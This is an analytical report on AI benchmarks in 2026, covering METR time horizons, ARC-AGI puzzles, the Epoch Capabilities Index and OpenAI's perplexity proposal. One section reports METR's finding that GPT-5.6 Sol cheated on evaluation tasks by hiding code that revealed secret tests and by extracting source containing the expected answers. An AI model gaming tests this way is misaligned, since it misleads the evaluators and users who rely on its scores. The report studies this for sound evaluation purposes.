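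The benchmark run alone is weak evidence that Astra is better than Sol. Astra solved two problems and Sol solved none, but if the models were equally good, both successes would be Astra's one time in four. The repeated attempts are more convincing. Excluding the run that first drew attention to problem 74, Astra solved it in all five attempts, while the other four models each tried it once and failed. If all nine attempts had the same chance of success, the five successes would all be Astra's only once in 126 times.

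### How task length and reliability interact

METR's time horizon combines difficulty and success rate in one number. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR measures it as follows:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
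2. It gives the model the same tasks, normally six times each, and a program scores the results.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve passes 50%, and again at 80%.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace four hours of an employee's day, since the people METR times are new to the task, like freelancers who have never seen the project.

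The choice of success rate makes a large difference. In late 2025, on the suite of tasks then in use, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and at 27 minutes for 80%. A curve of the kind METR uses has the form

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a steepness of about 0.58. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives tasks of about seven seconds. Nobody should take that number literally, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. They would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

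In a 2025 paper the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. Its measured 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, so something besides length must have made tasks hard for it, and it must have failed on some fairly short ones.

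The 80% figure isn't very stable either. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite (METR, 2026), which raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by 11%, and in March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's data file from October, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, puts Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours for 50% and 49 minutes for 80%. The 50% figure is almost back to its original value, but the 80% figure has nearly doubled for the same model.

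For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the same file gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. The first is more than double the figure for Opus 4.5, and the second is about 40% higher. But the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which is too wide to conclude that the newer model can handle longer tasks without being much more reliable. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, calls the measurement "extremely noisy." The newsletter explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of the model's upper limit.

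METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that figure is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figures, the models still fail on about half of such tasks.

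Success rates on everyday work appear to be lower. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the March figures at 23% and 13%, so the rates rose quickly, but success on even the shorter tasks remained below 50%. Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and on 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

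These are estimates from inside one company, and its tasks differ from METR's. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats the gap as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Calling the chart "badly misleading" seems too strong, since METR states that it covers clean, well-specified tasks. But he is right that the chart doesn't show the success rate for a messy job. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, warns against reading too much even into the 80% figures, since METR's original tasks involved no other agents and mistakes had consequences in few of them.

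### When some of the successes are cheating

A success rate also depends on what the testers accept as a success. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

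The same runs give three very different 50% horizons:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these three figures robust. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving the cheats out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. The third figure partly reflects Sol's ability to exploit the test, which is a real skill but not the one METR set out to measure.

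The first of the three figures is the most useful for someone who wants work done as requested, because a program that passes the tests only by reading them is worthless. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even this figure might not hold under a different prompt. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

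### The o3 preview and the o3 that customers got

A result can also fail to repeat because the product isn't the system the developer demonstrated. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored about 75% on ARC-AGI-1 when it generated six answers per puzzle and about 88% when it generated 1,024. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize retested it on semi-private puzzles. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort.

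OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, adapted for chat and other products, and that it used less computation. Because the model, the effort and the number of answers all changed, nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop. The December result was genuine, but customers could not buy that performance in April.

By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had matched the preview's lower score far more cheaply, so anyone who expected this within a year or so would have been right. The preview was a good indication of what AI systems could soon do at a reasonable price, but not of how the product with the same name would perform.

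### When one success is enough

Reliability matters much less if someone can check answers easily. A model has to find a mathematical proof, a faster algorithm or a security flaw in a program only once. If it fails 99 times and then produces a correct proof, the theorem is as well established as if the first attempt had worked. For an attacker who can keep trying, pass@k is the relevant measure, and a pass^k close to zero is little evidence that the program is secure.

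Checking affects the cost as well. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and attempts succeed with probability p, the average cost of a confirmed success is

(a + v) ÷ p

An agent that succeeds on one attempt in five at $5 each costs $25 per success if a computer checks the answers for almost nothing. If an expert has to check them, at $100 of time per answer, the cost rises to $525. On FrontierMath Erdős, checking is nearly free, and Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. They suggest this may be modest for an important open problem.

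This argument is sound, but it applies only when the model has some chance of solving the problem in question. With a perfect checker and five tries per task, the imaginary model that solves every task half the time would reach 97%, while the model that always solves the same half would stay at 50%.

It also requires a checker the model can't exploit. Epoch AI uses a program called Comparator, which confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture, rejects any extra assumptions, and replays the whole proof in an environment the model can't alter. METR's automatic scoring was evidently easier to exploit, at least for Sol. Even with Lean, a mathematician still has to check the formal statement and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes in its coverage of OpenAI's ten results.

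Checking proofs takes more work when they are written in ordinary language. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That is good evidence of what the four systems could do together, but a mathematician who asked one of them for a proof would still have needed a referee to check it.

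## Does a high score show abstract reasoning that carries over to other tasks?

A high score on ARC puzzles or games usually reflects some abstract reasoning, but it is weak evidence of how a system would do on other kinds of tasks. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is named after. For instance, an arithmetic test made of word problems partly measures reading.

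A high score may not show abstract reasoning that carries over to other tasks, for two reasons. The system may have reached the right answers by a rule the designers didn't intend, which then fails on a slightly different problem. Or it may have real skill that doesn't extend beyond the test. New problems and repeated trials can't settle either doubt, because a system can find an unintended rule in a new puzzle, and can do so on every trial.

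### Right answers from unintended rules

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a set of ARC-style puzzles that test whether a system has grasped a concept. The set covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 test grids for each.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 grids to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt per grid and had to state its rule in words as well as draw the answer. The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended if it captured the concept, unintended if it fit the examples without capturing the concept, or incorrect if it didn't fit the examples. They did the same with rules that people had written for the 2023 benchmark.

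In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent colours, sort them by code number, and return the one with the second-lowest number. This works for the row 2, 5, 7, because 5 is both the middle colour and the second-lowest number. If the row is 5, 2, 7, the right answer is 2, but the rule still gives 5.

The table shows the results when the models received the grids as numbers and could run Python code.

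| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an intended rule | With an unintended or incorrect rule | With an unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that missed the concept. If only answers with an intended rule count, o3 solved 55% of the grids and people solved between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclear human rules were intended ones. People probably used fewer shortcuts, since the unclear rules were unlikely to all be shortcuts, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The 73% score for people counts only first attempts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning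 Tasks* (2023) gives human accuracy on the same benchmark as 91%.

The people saw coloured pictures, so they had no code numbers to sort. Beger and colleagues accept that people who received numbers might have used similar shortcuts. They reply that their target is the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, which fails either way. That seems right, though their standard for an intended rule is sometimes strict. They count it as a shortcut when Gemini defines "outside" as the area connected to the edge of the grid, which is how many programmers would define it. (Gemini's full rule does have a flaw, because it would leave the middle of a thick shape unchanged.)

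They also ran a small test of whether newer models depend on the usual digit code for colours. They gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC puzzles twice with the ten digits and twice with symbols such as "!" and "?" in their place. With symbols, its ARC-AGI-1 score fell from 77% to 63% in the first run and from 81% to 67% in the second. Its ARC-AGI-2 score fell by 6 and 10 points. They conclude that training on ARC tasks has made models overfit to the digits. But ordinary text and code also contain far more tables of digits than of punctuation marks, which could explain some of the drop. Shuffling the digits among the colours would have been a better test because it keeps the familiar format. GPT-5.2 also still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so most of its ability on them didn't depend on the digit code.

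### Winning a level with the wrong theory

A model can also pass a level of a game with a wrong account of how the game works. For its May 2026 analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each public game, and a person checked the findings. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions, although its reasoning wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match and push shapes, but Opus kept clicking each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

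More often, the models identified what an action did but couldn't work out what it was for. By its sixth step in the game cd82, Opus had identified that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined them to copy the pattern in the corner. The models also treated new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout.

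ARC Prize describes the difference between the two models in terms of compression, meaning the reduction of observations to a working theory. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory too early and act on it. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept moving on to others. In a game about mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect, then turned to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. This contrast may be partly due to how the reasoning was collected. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so its reasoning comes from a separate mode designed to draw out more explicit descriptions. A model that has to explain itself at every step may list more ideas than it would otherwise consider.

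Astra's notes from September are very different. They record the lengths of moving parts and include plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered series of changes to two coloured parts. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. In them, Astra goes from knowing what each control does to planning with several of them, a step that Opus missed in cd82.

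### Can one trust what a model writes?

All of this evidence depends on what the models wrote, and a model can write a rule that had nothing to do with how it found its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched its grid, and for every model more than 90% did. This rules out careless or random explanations, but a model could still have found the grid in some other way and then described it. The rules also varied from run to run. When the researchers repeated 48 of the grids three times, only about 55% of them got a rule of the same class every time. A single rule therefore shows one way a model sometimes approaches a puzzle.

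Astra's notes are better evidence than an explanation written afterward, because Astra had to rely on them in the Standard harness, where a wrong coordinate would have led to a wrong click. But ARC Prize chose which notes to print, so readers can't tell how typical they are.

The absence of written reasoning is much weaker evidence. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, searched public records of play for signs that a player had understood each rule of a game. In the Standard harness, Astra finished 12 of the 25 public games, and its record showed that it understood 77.5% of the rules it could have encountered. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, it finished all 25, but the figure was 41.2%. Astra can hardly have understood less in the runs where it finished every game, and the figure was lower because most of its reasoning was not visible in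 the public records.

Written reasoning is most useful as a source of predictions. If Claude really sorts colours by number, changing the numbers should change its answer, and a tester can check that without trusting Claude's explanation.

### When a low score hides an ability

A low score can also understate a model's reasoning. When Beger and colleagues showed the puzzles as pictures, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but gave an intended rule for 40.0% of them. It often found the rule but got the size of the grid or the position of an object wrong. Formatting errors can also lower a score. Without tools, Claude scored 60.2% on the text version, and 72.5% when the researchers also accepted correct grids with extra brackets or commas.

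The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when a team at Apple released a paper on language models that reason at length before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave such models four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least

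2ⁿ − 1 moves

which is 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks and nearly always failed with eight or more. The other models' accuracy also fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to reason less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning tasks.

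Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a comment that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the failures came from the test. The objections have held up unevenly:

- Some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat with k seats only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With three seats the limit is five pairs, but Apple had also tested six or more and counted those as failures. Lawsen was right about this, and Apple dropped these cases. The main result hardly changed, because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, which takes only 11 moves.
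- The answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take some 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is over the models' limit of 64,000. Apple removed the sizes above 12. But the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, and eight take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen later conceded that length limits couldn't explain this, and suggested that models choose to stop early.
- The models knew the method. Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that solves 15 disks, and reported "very high accuracy" without giving figures. Apple answered that this program is a standard one that models have probably seen in training, so writing it reveals little about reasoning.

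With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40, which would not have happened if they had only cut their answers short. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model that made its first illegal move at move 23 of a 127-move puzzle, wrote another 40 moves, and then declared the puzzle solved.

This shows that many of the failures were real mistakes, but not that the models failed to understand the puzzle. A model that understood the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but made a mistake on one move in a hundred would get through 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, 127 moves 28% of the time, and 255 moves 8% of the time. Its score would fall sharply as the solutions got longer, even though its understanding stayed the same. Apple found that one model still failed at eight disks with the randomness in its word choice turned off, but a model can make such mistakes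 without randomness too. Tower of Hanoi scores therefore seem to measure mostly how reliably a model carries out a long procedure.

The river-crossing result is harder to attribute to slips, because the solution takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has fewer worked examples of this puzzle, so the models had less to learn from. All the models in the experiment date from early 2025 or before, so the results shouldn't be applied to Astra without a new test.

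### GPT-5.6 Sol's uneven results

Even a system that finds the intended rules may be good only at tasks like those in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how hard this is to judge. It scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Yet METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours, measured by how long tasks take skilled people.

Sceptics can cite these results as evidence that a model's skill depends on its training, since developers train their models heavily on code and grid puzzles, and Sol made little progress on unfamiliar games. Defenders of the models can use the results to question the test. They can argue that a model that completes long software tasks can evidently explore, plan and correct itself, so a score of 7.8% must be measuring something else. They have good evidence for this, because Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, to 38%, when the harness let it keep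 its reasoning between moves. But that is still far below its ARC-AGI-2 score, so the harness doesn't explain the whole gap.

Sol's score of zero on FrontierMath Erdős is only weak evidence that it can't solve truly new problems, because professional mathematicians hadn't solved those conjectures either.

### Does practice on some puzzles help with others?

A more direct test is to let a system practise on some tasks and then give it others. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) does this with ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The system works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times with different grids, often with long gaps in between. The penalty is one point for a wrong answer or a request for an example, and 16 points for failing the puzzle. After this practice, the system can no longer learn and takes two tests of 100 puzzles each, one with new grids for the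 25 old rules and one with puzzles it never practised.

The score compares the system with a copy of itself whose memory is wiped before every puzzle:

share saved = (cost with wiped memory − cost with kept memory) ÷ cost with wiped memory

If the wiped copy spends 8 points per puzzle on average and the system that remembers spends 6, it has saved 25%.

| What the system keeps | Saved on practised rules | Saved on new puzzles |
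|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash: the examples it paid for | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: a program for each rule | 81% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: notes and programs, with expert advice on what to save | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B: changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

In the first three rows, the savings on new puzzles are too small to distinguish from zero. Stored notes and programs helped a lot when a rule recurred, but hardly at all otherwise. Most agent software did worse still when Lenton and colleagues ran it without expert advice. One program did store a rule for every puzzle, but it showed the model only six notes at a time and selected them before the next puzzle was known.

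Only the gains from training carried over to new puzzles. Qwen, a small model, played the puzzles and was trained to copy what GLM, a stronger model with expert advice, would have done in the same positions. Qwen then solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles, up from 18. Part of this gain came from learning to use the agent software, since the untrained Qwen had solved 31 with a simpler interface. The rest suggests that Qwen became better at ARC puzzles in general.

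The new puzzles were still ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so the experiment shows that skill can carry over from some grid puzzles to others. It doesn't test whether the practice helps with anything else. Most of the runs also used small models, and stronger ones might make better use of their notes.

### How people play the same games

People seem to approach unfamiliar games in a way that doesn't depend on exact details, which is one reason to expect their skill to carry over to other tasks. Liu and colleagues paid people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and collected 144 completed games from 64 players. They compared these with 119 games won by AI models in elaborate harnesses.

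People and models compared the games to familiar ones at similar rates, people in 26% of games and models in 22%. One player thought an object was a teleporting pipe from Mario, tried it, and dropped the idea. Such comparisons are apparently normal even for winners, so GPT-5.5's mistake in ARC Prize's May analysis was to keep comparing a new game to Breakout when the comparison didn't work.

People gave a rough description of a rule in 50% of their games, compared with 14% for the models. In the maze game tu93, a player remarked that an enemy was following her path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out its timing. A model recorded a patrol in the same game as five row numbers and a cycle of eight moves. People also had no particular hypothesis behind 41% of the actions they took to learn something, compared with 11% for the models.

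An exact description works well in a small game where nothing happens by chance. In a larger or messier setting, a player may have to rely on an approximate one. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest building games too complex to model cell by cell, which would test whether the models' success depends on the current games being simple.

These comparisons are only suggestive. The study included only the games people finished, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. People talking aloud are naturally vaguer than programs writing code, so a vaguer explanation doesn't necessarily show less understanding. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked samples by hand and found 97 of 100 labels for understanding correct.

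### Does Astra's result amount to general intelligence?

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it held to this in September. Its two reasons are that the games have a narrow format and that their rules and goals are fixed, unlike most of what people deal with in the real world.

The case that a high score does show reasoning that carries over to other tasks is stronger than it may look. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill as efficiently as a human, and it designed the test to find what AI still lacked. Astra then beat the human baseline even on efficiency, where ARC Prize had expected machines to stay behind. Someone who shares Greg Brockman's view that OpenAI has reached AGI could fairly ask what evidence would be enough if each solved test leads to a harder one.

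ARC Prize's best answer rests on the words "any skill", because a few dozen small games can't show that a system could learn to run a kitchen or settle a dispute between colleagues. Astra was also efficient only in the number of moves it made. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game they attempted. The argument about cost may not last, since the cost of a given ARC score has fallen quickly before, but lower costs wouldn't affect the argument about the range of skills tested.

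ARC Prize also takes the broader view that models reason well only in areas their training covers. Several results fit this view. The models Apple tested did far better on the Tower of Hanoi, which appears widely online, than on a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. GPT-5.2 scored lower when symbols replaced the familiar digits. Qwen improved on new ARC puzzles after training on ARC puzzles, but notes alone didn't have that effect.

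Sol's scores on the public games depended so heavily on the harness that a lack of training can't fully explain the low ones.

The view is also hard to test because "covered by training" has no agreed meaning. A fair test would use a model with published training data, such as Olmo 3. Researchers would state which kinds of tasks the data covers before measuring how well the model does on other kinds.

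## How well do benchmark gains predict further progress?

Benchmark gains have predicted further gains on similar tasks fairly well about a year ahead, provided the forecaster used a sensible scale. They have been much worse at predicting when AI systems would manage the messier work that benchmarks leave out.

To forecast progress from benchmark scores, forecasters pick a measure, fit a curve to past results, and extend the curve to a future date with a range around it. When that date comes, they check whether the result fell inside the range. The choice of measure matters a great deal because some scoring rules make steady progress look like no progress followed by a sudden jump.

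### How a scoring rule can create a jump

ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio between the human's actions and the system's. Suppose four successive versions of a system play the same level:

| Actions needed, compared with the human | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| The same number | 100% |

Each version needs about half as many actions as the one before, but the score rises from 1% to 4%, then to 25%, then to 100%. A straight line through the first two scores would give 7% for the third version, not 25%. Under ARC Prize's limit on actions, the first version would score zero.

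Squaring probably explains little of the actual rise in 2026, since the leading models mostly either failed to finish a level or played it efficiently. The order of the levels may matter more, because later levels count for more and a system reaches them only by completing the earlier ones. Suppose a game has six levels, and a system has the same chance of completing each level it reaches, always at human pace. Its average score is 3% if that chance is 30%, 15% if it is 60%, and 64% if it is 90%. So a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% within two months, as from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, doesn't by itself show that the underlying ability jumped.

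Ordinary percentages have a similar problem at both ends. A model can improve a lot while still failing nearly every question on a hard test, and near 100% it has no room left to improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* deals with this in its combined mathematics index by using a formula from educational testing:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With d at 160 and a at 0.2, models with abilities of 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180 would score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Each ten-point increase in ability raises the score by a different amount, first by 10 percentage points, then by 38, 38 and 10. A forecaster can estimate the abilities from the scores and fit a line to the abilities.

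### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is useful only over a narrow range of ability, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, explains the principle. If an old model and a middling one take the same easy test, and the middling one and a new one take the same hard test, the middling model's scores let us compare the old model with the new one. The method assumes nothing about how fast models improve, so a straight line in the results comes from the data.

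The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also notes that developers were putting more effort into reinforcement learning at about the time progress sped up.

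Epoch AI publishes its projections weekly, which makes them easy to check. In its data from 1 September 2026, the latest record-holder dated from June. Epoch AI used that data to project a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began rolling out Astra that day, and Epoch AI later scored it at 167.

This prediction succeeded, but the test was not very demanding, because the range is almost nine points wide, or more than seven months of progress at the current rate. The older trend, for non-reasoning models, would have failed badly, since it gives about 145 when extended to September 2026. A forecaster could not have told from the scores before 2024 that a new training method was about to make the trend steeper.

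Small differences on the index mean little. Gemini 3 Pro is two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in one edition and slightly behind it in a later one.

The trend could already be changing again inside the companies. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

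The public index shows no such change, partly because METR's figure includes unreleased models. Another possible reason is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, as Naam points out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that progress in the earlier years may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. Outsiders can't weigh these explanations properly because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

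### Why the doubling times differ

METR's time horizon is measured in hours, so unlike a percentage score, it can keep rising as long as someone supplies longer tasks. Forecasters usually take its logarithm, which turns repeated doubling into a straight line, but they disagree about how steep the line is. In its January 2026 update, METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, while the whole series since 2019 gives more than six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

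Each figure can be correct for its own period. If growth sped up around 2024, an average that includes the earlier years will show slower growth. The short period contains fewer models, so each new estimate can noticeably change the slope of the trend line. The 89-day figure also predates METR's March correction to its curve fitting.

The choice strongly affects a forecast. METR's current figure for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, is about 4.9 hours at 50% success. The table extrapolates this figure 283 days forward, to Astra's release, at three growth rates. The middle rate comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update.

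| Growth rate | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | 44 hours |
| Tenfold growth per year (doubling every 110 days) | 29 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 12 hours |

According to Faisal, The Information reported a horizon of about one working week (roughly 40 hours) and a current doubling time of 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold growth per year. The result is second-hand, and METR obtained it with a new set of tasks. It is still evidence against the seven-month rate, but it doesn't show which of the two faster rates is more accurate, because the uncertainty in a single horizon is much larger than the difference between 29 and 44 hours.

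### Where the tasks run out

The tasks behind METR's original time horizons couldn't have settled this, because most had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR came to regard any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. If the press has reported the November result correctly, it suggests that the acceleration was mostly real.

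The models did much worse on the new tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can't check answers of this kind, so developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to improve the models on these tasks.

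The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another way METR has tried to get around the ceiling. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than the person for the same money.

METR tried this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR roughly estimates that each further 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work. It gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each. Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The measure is graded, so it can record a small improvement on a problem that no system will ever finish.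 But it is expensive to run, and so far it covers only one project.

### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no test questions at all. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The tester takes text that the model was not trained on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

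log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the result is 0.77. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score zero. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its internal code as the text. The table also shows the typical probability that each value implies, assuming natural logarithms as in the formula.

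| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Pachocki argues that this number will stay informative after today's benchmarks have saturated. He wants developers to agree on a value that they won't cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough, as defined by a concrete milestone. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

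Perplexity is an incomplete measure of overall progress because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including the training that teaches models to reason at length. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi observes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, the ECI rose by 27 points. A forecaster who watched only perplexity would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025.

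Nobody knows the lowest possible error, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. If it were 0.60, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, and a similar step from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove over two fifths. If it were 0.40, the step from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove only about a fifth. The same drop can therefore represent very different amounts of progress, depending on the minimum.

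Companies' scores are not always directly comparable, because models divide text into tokens in different ways and larger tokens are harder to predict. Microsoft got OpenAI's permission to use the same sample, and its MAI-2 Base model divides text the same way, so its score of 0.819 can be compared directly with OpenAI's. For models that divide text differently, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring the error per byte of text. Few companies will hand their private code to a competitor, so rivals would also need a shared sample.

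The hardest part is inferring capabilities from perplexity. OpenAI acknowledges that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value, and Pachocki doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. Forecasters may well be able to use perplexity to track how quickly pretraining is improving, but they need other tests to find out what the improved models can do.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch to saturation

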